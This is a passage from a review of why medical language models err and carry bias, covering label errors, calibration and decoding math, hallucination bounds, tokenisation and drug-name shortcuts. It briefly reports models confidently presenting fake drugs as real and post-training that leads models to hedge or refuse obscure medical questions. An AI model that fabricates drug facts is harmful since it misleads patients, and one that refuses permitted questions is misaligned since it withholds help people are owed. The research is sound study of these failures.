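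Some errors are obvious. A physician working on *Medmarks* (2026) found MedQA questions that depend on a missing photograph or heart tracing. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes an answer key that marked the wrong cranial nerve as the one associated with chewing. In ClinicalBench, the software mixed up drugs given in hospital with those prescribed at discharge. One MedCalc-Bench label seems to result from confusion between haemoglobin and albumin, two blood proteins.

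In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), individual annotators checking medical answers for factual errors tended to miss some that an adjudicator later confirmed.

These are all overall rates, so they do not establish label bias against any group of patients. An overall error rate of 2.9% could mean 2% for nine-tenths of the questions and 11% for the remaining tenth. If that tenth were the questions about pregnant women, the key would be seriously biased despite its low overall error rate.

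### Do label errors cause stereotypes?

For label errors to cause a stereotype, the labels must be wrong more often for one group, the model must learn that pattern, and the pattern must then affect its answers about new patients. Fine-tuning on labels is the most direct route, because it trains the model to produce the labels themselves.

Ye and colleagues showed that training on wrong labels can make a model less accurate. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. They rewarded one copy for matching the original MedCalc-Bench labels and the other for matching the recalculated ones, and kept everything else the same. On the 50 cases that physicians had worked through, the first copy averaged 38.4% correct and the second 51.9%. The team had picked these cases because the two sets of labels disagreed most on them, so the gap is larger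 than it would be on typical cases. The experiment measured calculation accuracy and did not test for stereotypes.

In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 12 billion weights to predict the triage levels that staff had assigned at a hospital in Bordeaux. They then gave it pairs of records that differed only in the patient's sex. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to receive a less urgent level. On the MIMIC-IV dataset, the gap was 2.2 points. The gap disappeared when the team removed all signs of sex from the records and retrained the model.

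A model that had learned a bias from triage staff would behave this way, but the experiment cannot confirm that explanation. The model may have picked up the association in pretraining, and nobody knows the correct urgency for each patient. Features of the edited text other than sex also affected the model's ratings. When the team changed only the wording of the notes, the model moved patients towards greater urgency whether the change was from male to female or from female to male. These shifts were about ten times as large as the sex gap, which averages about 0.01 of a level. Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider a gap of that size unlikely to matter for any individual patient.

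Fine-tuning on unequal labels does not always make a model more sensitive to a patient's identity. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on nurses' triage levels. When they added social details to a case, the fine-tuned model changed its answers less often than its base model did.

In pretraining, the link between wrong diagnoses and a model's errors is only an inference. The model learns to predict a diagnosis like any other text, without a separate set of labels. If a doctor mistakes a woman's heart attack for anxiety, a model trained on the doctor's note learns the mistake. But its training text may also include textbooks that describe heart attacks in women correctly, and a general-purpose model's training text rarely includes hospital notes. Such a model is more likely to learn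 the mistake indirectly, for instance from a research paper that counts diagnoses in hospital records.

Missed diagnoses also don't explain some of the best-known stereotypes. They make a disease look rarer in the group whose cases doctors miss, whereas GPT-4 generated too many Black patients with sarcoidosis and hypertension. Overdiagnosis could cause that excess, but so could the habit of mentioning race mainly when a patient is not White.

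To test properly whether label errors cause stereotypes in large language models, researchers would need to pretrain one model on a corpus in which one group's diagnoses are known to be wrong, and another on the same corpus with those diagnoses corrected. They would then compare the two models' stereotypes. Until someone does this, label errors remain a plausible but undemonstrated cause.

### How a biased answer key hides bias

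A biased key can also make a biased model look fair. In the two-group example, a model that predicts 18% and 12% matches the records exactly. A model that correctly predicts 20% for both appears to overestimate the disease by 2 percentage points in group A and 8 in group B. A developer who relied on the records would choose the biased model and might conclude that the accurate one was unfair to group B. The cost algorithm passed this kind of test, because its scores matched later spending about equally well for Black and White patients.

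*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five language models on emergency cases, using 9,346 pairs that differed in the patient's gender. It found gender bias in a consistent direction, even though the urgency ratings were well calibrated against actual hospital admissions within each group. Admission is a doctor's decision, so it may also be a biased standard.

Paired-case tests avoid part of this problem because they compare a model's two answers and need no answer key. They can show that a patient's identity changed the advice, but not which answer was right. To determine that, researchers need a standard that depends less on the original clinician's judgement, such as a laboratory result. Laboratory results are also incomplete, because patients whose doctors never ordered the test have none.

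## What next-token prediction does to common and rare patterns

In theory, a model that minimises its training error on next-token prediction reproduces the proportions in its corpus and does not exaggerate common patterns. If its output is more skewed than the corpus, the extra skew must have another cause. However, even a model that fits its corpus very well will get some rare facts wrong.

### The loss is lowest when the model copies the corpus

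Training measures error with the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the text, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

Suppose the words "The patient with sarcoidosis was a" appear many times in a corpus, followed by "woman" 60% of the time and "man" 40% of the time. If the model gives "woman" a probability of q and "man" the rest, its average loss is

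−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. The average loss is 0.673 at that point, 0.693 for a model that gives the two words equal probability, 0.778 for one that exaggerates the skew to 80%, and 1.848 for one that exaggerates it to 99%. Exaggerating the skew raises the loss because "man" still comes next 40% of the time.

The same holds for any number of tokens. Let p be each token's share in the corpus and q its probability in the model. The average loss is −Σ p ln q, which exceeds the loss of a perfect copy by Σ p ln(p/q), a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Since ln z is never greater than z − 1,

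Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

The excess loss is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. Predicting one token at a time does not change this result. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that the log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so predicting tokens and predicting whole documents are the same objective.

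Real models only approximate this ideal, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining should still leave them roughly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match real frequencies on average. If a model's high-probability statements made up a larger share of its output than of real text, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, and training readily makes such simple improvements. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

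A model can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about a particular disease. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a fact's average influence on the weights is proportional to its frequency, so rare facts produce few and erratic updates. A model that has seen little text about a rare lung disease might instead describe the typical patient of a common one. Scarcity cannot fully explain why models reproduce their training text poorly, though, because the models trained on the Pile matched it no better on frequently mentioned diseases than on rare ones.

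### True statements can give the wrong proportions

A model copies the proportions in its training text, which can differ from those among patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a disease, of whom 400 are Black and 600 are White. If writers state race for 50% of the Black patients and 10% of the White patients, 200 texts will mention a Black patient and 60 will mention a White patient. Black patients will then account for 77% of the texts that state race (200 out of 260), although they are 40% of the patients.

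A model that copies these texts perfectly will usually leave race out, as 740 of the 1,000 texts do. When prompted for the patient's race, however, it will follow the other 260 texts and describe 77% of its patients as Black. The output is no more skewed than the text, so this is not amplification. It is still far from the real population, even though every sentence in the corpus is true.

For two groups, the odds in the text equal the real odds multiplied by the ratio of the mention rates. In this example, the real odds of 2:3 multiplied by 5 give 10:3. In the real admission notes that Balderston and colleagues read, the ratio was smaller, about 2, which would turn the 40% into 57%.

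### Low temperature turns a lead into a larger one

A model gives each possible next token a probability, and separate software then picks one, a step called decoding. Many systems let the user set a temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, it squares each probability, so a 60/40 split becomes 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69/31.

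| Decoding setting | Larger group's share if the model gives it 60% | Larger group's share if the model gives it 77% |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 55% | 65% |
| Temperature 1 (unchanged) | 60% | 77% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 92% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 84% | 99% |
| Always take the likeliest token | 100% | 100% |

Low temperatures cause true amplification. If 40% of patients with a disease are Black, selective mention and a temperature of 0.5 would together make 92% of the generated patients Black. Raising the temperature above 1 does not reliably correct this, because it pushes all groups towards equal shares, whatever the real proportions are.

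Other decoding methods remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 90%. If a model gives four groups 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the first three reach 95%, so the software discards the fourth. A thousand generated patients would then include nobody from that group. Badhe and colleagues note that the correct token for a rare fact is often among the discarded tokens.

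### Post-training can sharpen the model itself

Post-training can have the same effect as a low temperature, but it changes the model's own probabilities. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model keeps giving a few typical answers although many others would be acceptable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this to preference tuning, because the people who rate answers tend to favour familiar text.

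They model a rater's reward for an answer as

r = r_true + α ln p

where r_true is the answer's real quality, p is its probability in the model before preference tuning, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Preference tuning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence. If q is the answer's new probability, tuning therefore maximises the average, over the model's answers, of

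r − β ln(q/p)

This equals −β ln(q / (p e^(r/β))). By the inequality used for the training loss, its average is highest when q is proportional to p e^(r/β). Substituting the formula for the reward gives

q ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true/β)

When two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both and cancels out, leaving the old probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. This power is greater than 1 whenever raters prefer typical text. If α equals β, the power is 2 and a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, the same as at a temperature of 0.5. If β is a tenth of α, the power is 11 and the split becomes 99/1.

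A request for a teaching case about sarcoidosis fits this description, because a case about a Black woman can be as good as one about a White man. A choice between two painkillers fits it less well, because one drug may be clearly better, and its quality would then also affect the choice.

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. This supports the theory, but matching on correctness does not rule out that clear writing is both more typical and more helpful. The test covered general answers and did not examine whether raters prefer stereotypical patients.

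Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety, before preference tuning begins. Zhang and colleagues compared poems written by successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights. The diversity score was 45.4% before post-training, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning, so about 70% of the fall came before preference tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found, however, that supervised fine-tuning can leave answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

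In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose at random between equally likely options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. For some prompts, the odds in favour of one option were over a million to one (a natural-log gap of more than 14). Raising the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. As the title suggests, a model may describe the right proportions and still fail to produce them, so a lopsided set of generated patients does not prove that the model has learned a false association.

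As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers along with their probabilities. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to list states with probabilities, its figures closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, one of the corpora in which researchers have counted race and disease terms. Asking for probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that requesting a list of answers worked about as well. If the method worked equally well for invented patients, it would reproduce the proportions in the corpus, including the effects of selective mention. Anyone who needs a realistic set of patients would do better to take the proportions from disease statistics and put them in the prompt.

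### Why facts seen once lead to errors

A model can also fail because it was trained on too few examples. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on how often a calibrated model hallucinates (produces plausible false statements). Their proof starts from an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a corpus contains 1,000 statements and 200 of them state facts that appear only once in the corpus, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of stating a fact that isn't in the corpus.

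A calibrated model must therefore devote about 20% of its output to statements that are not in its corpus. It has no means of telling which of these are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. In simplified form,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, so that no rule predicts them, that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, and that the training text contains no errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make clear that a "fact" here is any statement that the source of the text could produce, whether or not it is correct. A misdiagnosis that doctors often write down would count as a fact, so the limit leaves out errors of that kind, which add to it.

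Some medical details fit these assumptions. One case report may be the only text that gives the dose a particular patient tolerated or the mutation a particular family carried. Most medical knowledge fits less well, because physiology makes some unseen statements much more likely than others, and textbooks repeat important facts. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear repeatedly. Models have nevertheless often invented references to publications, which usually appear in several places, so there must be causes of error that the statistical limit does not cover. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be to blame.

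*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem subtracts two corrections from this lower limit: 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays and 100 million examples, they lower the limit only from 20% to about 18%. But the second correction is 90 percentage points with 10,000 examples, and the first is 200 points for a yes-or-no question. Either would push a 20% limit below zero, making it meaningless. The theorem therefore describes very large collections of facts, and gives no error rate for one rare disease or for a decision on whether to prescribe an opioid.

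Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing actors, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed well below 100% partly because miscalibration rose too.

They then repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, which made the models overconfident about those examples. Hallucinations fell by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Developers usually remove duplicates from a corpus, but this result suggests that repeating reliable text about rare diseases might help. However, the experiments used only films and invented biographies, and the results may differ for medicine.

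More data alone may not eliminate hallucinations. Das and Srivastava prove, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its corpus will very probably produce false ones, however large the corpus and whether or not the model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala's own result left this open because, without an extra assumption, their limit weakens as the corpus grows. The model can avoid producing false statements by declining to answer or by looking the fact up.

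### Standard grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a diagnosis that has a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.3 points more on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. None of the ten is specifically medical, but multiple-choice medical exams are normally marked the same way.

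The best guess under this scoring is the most probable diagnosis, which is usually a common disease when a patient's symptoms are unclear. A model trained to maximise such scores would name that disease without expressing doubt, and a patient with a rare disease would not be warned that something else is possible.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A model with 30% confidence would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing (0.3 − 0.7 × 3), so it would score better by abstaining.

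The published version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each question twice and declined when the two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors, but it also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which was worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

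These results show that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but not how much of a model's guessing those scores caused. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. The survey by Badhe and colleagues describes an opposite effect as well, in which post-training teaches models to hedge or refuse when a question is obscure. Post-training could therefore lead a model to give either a confident guess or an unhelpful refusal when asked about a rare disease.

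### When the common disease should come first

Naming a common disease ahead of a rare one is often correct, even when the symptom is more typical of the rare one. Suppose 10,000 people have a common disease and 100 have a rare one, and a symptom occurs in 20% of the first group and 90% of the second. The symptom then appears in 2,000 people with the common disease and 90 with the rare one. A patient who has the symptom and one of these diseases has only about a 4% chance of having the rare one.

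A more specific test can reverse the order. If it is positive in 2 of the 2,000 patients with the common disease (0.1%) and 45 of the 90 with the rare one (50%), a patient who tests positive has a 96% chance of having the rare disease. A model that still ranks the common disease first for that patient is wrong.

Both calculations use the number of real patients, whereas a model trained on next-token prediction learns from the number of texts about each disease. The two numbers can differ greatly, because doctors publish case reports about unusual patients. If a corpus described the two diseases equally often, a model that copied it would start from even odds. Given the symptom alone, it would assign the rare disease an 82% chance instead of 4%, and a clinic that followed it would order many needless tests.

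The opposite error can affect diseases from regions that publish little medical research. If the common disease is really 100 times as common as the rare one, but the corpus mentions it 10,000 times as often, the model gives the rare disease a probability of only 18% after the positive test, instead of the correct 96%.

Case reports can also misrepresent a disease's typical symptoms. A heart attack that causes only jaw pain is more likely to be published than one that causes crushing chest pain. Textbooks and guidelines counteract this by stating how often diseases and symptoms occur. A model may learn to repeat those figures correctly, but the training loss does not ensure that it ranks diagnoses in line with them.

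The style of a prompt may also affect the model's answer, because the loss rewards matching the text that follows each particular context. A prompt that opens like a published case, with "A 34-year-old woman presented with", resembles text in which the diagnosis is often unusual, whereas the same symptoms written in emergency department abbreviations resemble text in which the diagnosis is usually common. Neither style indicates how common a disease is where the patient lives. A cough that lasts for weeks, for example, is much more likely to be tuberculosis in some countries than in others.

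## How splitting words and names into tokens affects medical answers

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has whole tokens mainly for common words, so it is most likely to split rare diseases, new drugs and uncommon names into pieces. This splitting makes models more expensive to train and use, especially outside English, but the evidence that it causes clinical stereotypes is weak.

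### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

Many developers use byte-pair encoding to build the tokeniser's vocabulary, its fixed list of tokens. The method starts with single characters or bytes and joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, as Mehta, Subramani and colleagues explain in *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026). It repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

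Suppose a tiny corpus contains "woman" 50 times, "diagnosis" 20 times and "osteoporosis" twice.

1. Every word starts as separate letters. The pairs in "woman" each occur 50 times, so the first four merges turn it into a single token.
2. The most frequent pair is now "o" and "s". It occurs once in each "diagnosis" and twice in each "osteoporosis", 24 times in all, so the fifth merge creates "os".
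3. The next two merges extend this to "osis", the ending that both words share.
4. Five more merges complete "diagnosis".

If the developer stops there, "woman" and "diagnosis" have their own tokens, while "osteoporosis" remains in eight pieces: os, t, e, o, p, o, r and osis. The longer pieces, os and osis, exist partly because more common words also contain them. The tokeniser splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

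Real vocabularies are much larger, but many medical words still don't have their own token. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, yet its tokeniser splits "Osteoporosis" into O, ste, opor and osis, according to Balde, Roy and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Faster with Better Tokens*. This keeps "osis", a Greek ending for a disease, but breaks up "osteo", which means bone. *MedEIR* (2025) shows a general tokeniser splitting "amoxicillin" into am, ox, ici and llin, which breaks up the "-cillin" that marks the drug as a type of penicillin.

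In principle, splitting a word does not change what a model can learn, because the word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If "Osteoporosis" should come next 2% of the time, a model can give "O" 10%, then "ste" 20%, then the last two pieces nearly 100% each. In practice, small errors in these probabilities can multiply, and Balde and colleagues point out that the model also has to assemble the word's meaning from several positions.

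### Do poor splits harm medical models?

*Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su, 2023) suggested that the way a tokeniser splits medical words matters little. The team scored tokenisers on how well they divide these words into meaningful parts, such as "nephr" (kidney) and "ectomy" (surgical removal). A standard biomedical tokeniser scored 19 out of 100, and the team built one that scored 49. They then trained two models of the same older type as ClinicalBERT on the same 4 billion words, one with each tokeniser. The two models were almost equally good at finding the names of diseases, chemicals and genes in text.

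The model seemed to correct for bad splits as it processed text. The standard tokeniser cut "epicarditis", an inflammation of the heart's outer lining, into epic, ardi and tis. The word's closest neighbours based on these pieces alone were words with the same pieces, such as "epicardium". After the whole model had processed the word, its closest neighbours included "perimyocarditis", a related inflammation that is split quite differently.

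Mehta and colleagues found that newer models also reassemble split words. They copied the model's internal state at one piece of a split word into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. If the model then writes the whole word, the copied state must already have contained it. The tokeniser splits the name "Layla" into L, ay and la. "Lay" appeared after the model's first layer of processing, and the full name appeared after the fifth.

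The 2023 experiment was limited because even its worse tokeniser came from biomedical text. *Specialised or Generic?* (2025) compared medical tokenisers with general ones in models for radiology reports. Models without pretraining did better with the medical tokenisers, but pretraining narrowed the gap in some cases.

Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, reported that general models tended to do worse on inputs whose words were badly split. They scored how badly the tokeniser had split each input's words, then compared the inputs a model answered correctly with those it got wrong. By their best scoring method, the splitting was significantly worse in the inputs answered wrongly for 17 of 28 combinations of model and task. None of the seven tasks was medical.

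That score also depends on the probability the model assigned to each piece of a split word, so it partly measures how unfamiliar the content is. Simply counting the input tokens gave a significant result in 12 of the 28 combinations, which suggests that some of the harder questions were just longer. Pawar and colleagues call splitting a weak cause of errors but claim only a correlation.

Balde and colleagues ran a more direct test. They continued the pretraining of two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), on 100 million tokens of medical text. One version of each model kept its original vocabulary, and the other had 10,000 medical tokens added to it. In documents with many split words, the new tokens cut Llama's average number of pieces per word from 1.25 to 1.09. The models then summarised case reports.

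| Study | What it compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues | Two biomedical models with better or worse word splits | The better splits changed scores for finding medical names by −0.4 to +0.7 points out of 100 |
| Pawar and colleagues | Right and wrong answers from four general models | Wrong answers had significantly worse splits in 17 of 28 combinations |
| Balde and colleagues | Models with and without extra medical tokens | The extra tokens changed overlap with reference summaries by −0.3 to +0.7 points out of 100 |

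The medical tokens let the adapted models reach their best results after 3,500 training steps instead of 7,500 or 8,000. When another AI model graded 100 of the summaries for coherence, relevance and faithfulness, the adapted models also scored 0.2 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale. The grader may have given them higher scores partly because their vocabulary was more technical.

These results conflict less than their titles suggest. A model with enough medical training can largely make up for poor splits, and a better vocabulary lets it do so with less training. Some developers already use such a vocabulary, such as the mix of general and medical tokens in the medical model *Baichuan-M1* (2025).

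### The cost in other languages

Token counts differ far more between languages than between medical and everyday English. Mehta and colleagues measured how many tokens a recent Qwen model uses for the same text in 111 languages. Hindi takes over four times as many as English, and Odia, another Indian language, about ten times as many, although the texts have similar numbers of characters. A patient who writes in Odia may therefore wait longer and pay more for the same answer, and a long medical history takes up more of the model's limited input.

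*Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found that tokenisers split Arabic medical text more finely than English. It offers this as a plausible reason why performance in Arabic falls more sharply as tasks get harder. But languages that tokenisers split finely usually also have little training text, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

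### Drugs that exist only as an ending

The World Health Organization's naming system gives related drugs a shared ending. A model that has never seen a drug's name can therefore guess its class from the ending, as a pharmacist might. This leads to errors when the drug does not exist or differs from others with the same ending.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested this with a list of drug-name parts from the American Medical Association. For each real drug, they made a fake one by joining an invented beginning to the real ending, so that "ampicillin" became "dimicillin". They also made a nonsense word with neither part of the real name, such as "dimiglimto". They confirmed through Google searches that no fake name belonged to an actual drug.

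Ten models answered two kinds of question. The first, "What is dimicillin?", was multiple choice. The options were the definition that fits the name's ending, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". The second asked whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a particular condition, and another AI model judged whether the reply treated the drug as real. Its judgements matched those of human annotators on 92% of 300 replies.

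The models accepted fake drug names more often than nonsense words, so the ending alone could be enough for a model to accept a name. Some accepted "tablecillin". In the multiple-choice test, larger models, such as the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, chose the definition that fits the ending more often than models with 7 billion weights.

Medical models had the worst results on the open questions. Meditron3, a medically tuned version of Qwen2.5, treated 71% of the fake drugs as real, compared with 36% for its base model. It also accepted most nonsense words, so medical tuning seems to have made it more likely to treat any name in a medical question as a drug. The most cautious model had been trained to reason before answering. Asking the other models to reason first generally reduced their errors, but made them reject slightly more real drugs.

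It is unclear how many endings have this effect with any invented stem, because the paper's main text describes only a few as reliable, while an appendix describes many that way. The strongest examples are the endings of cancer drugs that block one particular protein.

### How much of a real drug's name the model uses

The same shortcut could shape answers about real drugs. To measure this, Mo and colleagues gave three open models four versions of each of 653 drug names and recorded the probability of the expected answer. Suppose the probability is 90% for the real name, 70% for an invented stem with the real ending, 15% for the real stem with an invented ending, and 10% when both parts are invented. The affix score, named after the technical term for a word part such as an ending, is

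(70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75

The ending alone therefore provides three-quarters of what the full name adds over nonsense. The stem score is (15 − 10)/(90 − 10), or about 0.06. The remaining 0.19 is the holistic score, the part that requires both the right stem and the right ending. The three scores add up to 1, although one can exceed 1 if another is negative.

The team averaged each score over ten invented versions of the name and sorted the drugs by their highest score. A drug had "no signal" if the model did not reliably separate its real name from nonsense.

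| Model and type of question | Mainly the ending | Mainly the whole name | Stem or a mixture | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 34 | 384 |
| OLMo 3, open question | 80 | 172 | 67 | 334 |
| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 40 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5, open question | 110 | 187 | 98 | 258 |
| Meditron3, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 55 | 242 |
| Meditron3, open question | 39 | 97 | 43 | 474 |

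The models relied mainly on the name's ending for 18% to 32% of drugs in the multiple-choice test and for 6% to 17% in the open questions. "No signal" was the largest group in every row. The models had little usable information about many of the drugs in this group, although Meditron3's high count in the open questions also reflects its tendency to accept nonsense.

Recognising a drug by its ending works well for identifying its class. OLMo 3 chose the right definition for 74% of the drugs it recognised mainly by their ending and 76% of those it recognised by the whole name. However, the wrong options came from unrelated drug classes, so the ending was usually enough to rule them out. In the open questions, OLMo 3 treated 59% of the drugs it recognised mainly by their ending as real medicines, compared with 70% of those it recognised by the whole name.

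The shortcut is more dangerous when two drugs share an ending but work differently. OLMo described antazoline, an antihistamine for eye allergies, as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. It also credited the experimental cancer drug seliciclib with the trial results of other drugs ending in "-ciclib". Mo and colleagues chose these two cases as examples and did not measure how often such mix-ups occur. They checked 70 replies that treated a fake drug as real, and 79% contained facts about a real drug.

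Readers could rarely spot the shortcut. When the team asked for explanations of 70 answers about real drugs that depended on the ending of the drug's name, each model mentioned the ending in three or fewer. Most replies that accepted a fake drug expressed no doubt. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the newest models tested, hedged in fewer than 2% of the replies in which it accepted a fake drug.

### Where the ending takes effect

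Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the ending affects the answer. They ran the model once on a fake drug name with a real ending and once on a nonsense word with the same number of tokens. They then copied the model's internal state at one layer and one token from the first run into the second, and measured how much this raised the probability of the answer that fits the ending.

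In both OLMo and Qwen, the copied state had a strong effect at the last token of the drug's name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. This suggests that the model first recognises the ending and then passes the information to where it chooses its answer. Copying the state from a real stem with an invented ending had much less effect.

The tokeniser does not seem to cause this reliance on endings. Mo and colleagues compared each drug's affix score with the number of tokens in its name and with how closely the splits matched the boundary between stem and ending. Neither measure was significantly related to the score in any of the three models.

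A drug's frequency in the training text mattered more. In OLMo's open corpus, drugs with more mentions had higher holistic scores. In the multiple-choice test, they also had lower affix scores, with a correlation of −0.21. These relationships are weak, but they fit the idea that a model relies on the ending of a drug's name when its training text contains little about the drug.

### Brand names and generic names

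Brand names usually lack these informative endings. "Sertraline" and "Zoloft" are the same antidepressant, so a model should give the same medical answer for both. In 2024, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested swaps between brand and generic names in *Language models are surprisingly fragile to drug names in biomedical benchmarks*. As the title indicates, the models performed poorly when the names were swapped. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports a related weakness, in which models rely too much on the name of a Chinese medicine to work out its ingredients.

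Patients are more likely than clinicians to see brand names in a model's replies. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, among replies that named the drug, "Zoloft" appeared in 35.3% of those to patients and 16.5% of those to clinicians. If a patient repeats the brand name in a later question, any weakness the model has with brand names could affect the answer.

### Whose names get a single token

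*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) checked 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida voter records, against the tokenisers of 12 models. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. "Emily" can be one token, while "Emilee" is split into "Emi" and "lee".

The next table covers 7,469 of the more common names that are strongly associated with one group. It gives the share that are a single token in at least one tokeniser.

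| Group associated with the name | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 35.1% | 64.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35.6% | 57.3% |
| Hispanic | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Black | 12.1% | 25.2% |

When a name must be a single token in all 12 tokenisers, the shares fall to 14.9% for White men's names and 1.4% for Black women's names. Length and popularity explain part of the difference, but after adjustment for both, the odds of having a single token were still 58% lower for Black-associated names than for White-associated names. However, "popularity" here means the number of people with the name, mostly Florida voters, while byte-pair encoding counts how often the name appears in text. A name can be common in journalism and novels without being common among voters.

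### From names to "clinical concern"

Nayeem and Rafiei then examined whether a single-token name affects how a model represents a patient. They formed 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one split name from the same racial and gender group and of similar popularity and length. They used half the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it.

The model read a short note about a patient with chest discomfort, followed by a phrase such as "In one adjective, Emily seems". The team read the probabilities of eight adjectives partway through the model's processing. Words such as "worried" and "ill" raised the clinical-concern score, while "healthy" and "fine" lowered it.

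Across three models, single-token names scored 0.059 higher than names split into several tokens, or about 2 percentage points more probability on the concerned adjectives. Nearly all of this came from Qwen, whose gap was 0.170, compared with 0.004 each for Llama and Ministral. In a wider set of eight models, two showed a clear gap in the opposite direction. More importantly, the average gap for the first three models had reversed to −0.213 at the output.

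The reversal does not support the prediction that groups with fewer single-token names would receive less concern on average, as they might have if the gap inside the models had carried through to their answers. Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that splitting causes the gap, because they could not measure how often each name appeared in the training text.

In an older experiment, An and Rudinger (2023, *Nichelle and Nancy*) held token length fixed. They put 686 first names into questions about everyday social situations and recorded which wrong answers the model chose for each name. They then tested whether a name's group could be predicted from these errors. With a fair model, the predictions would be about 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

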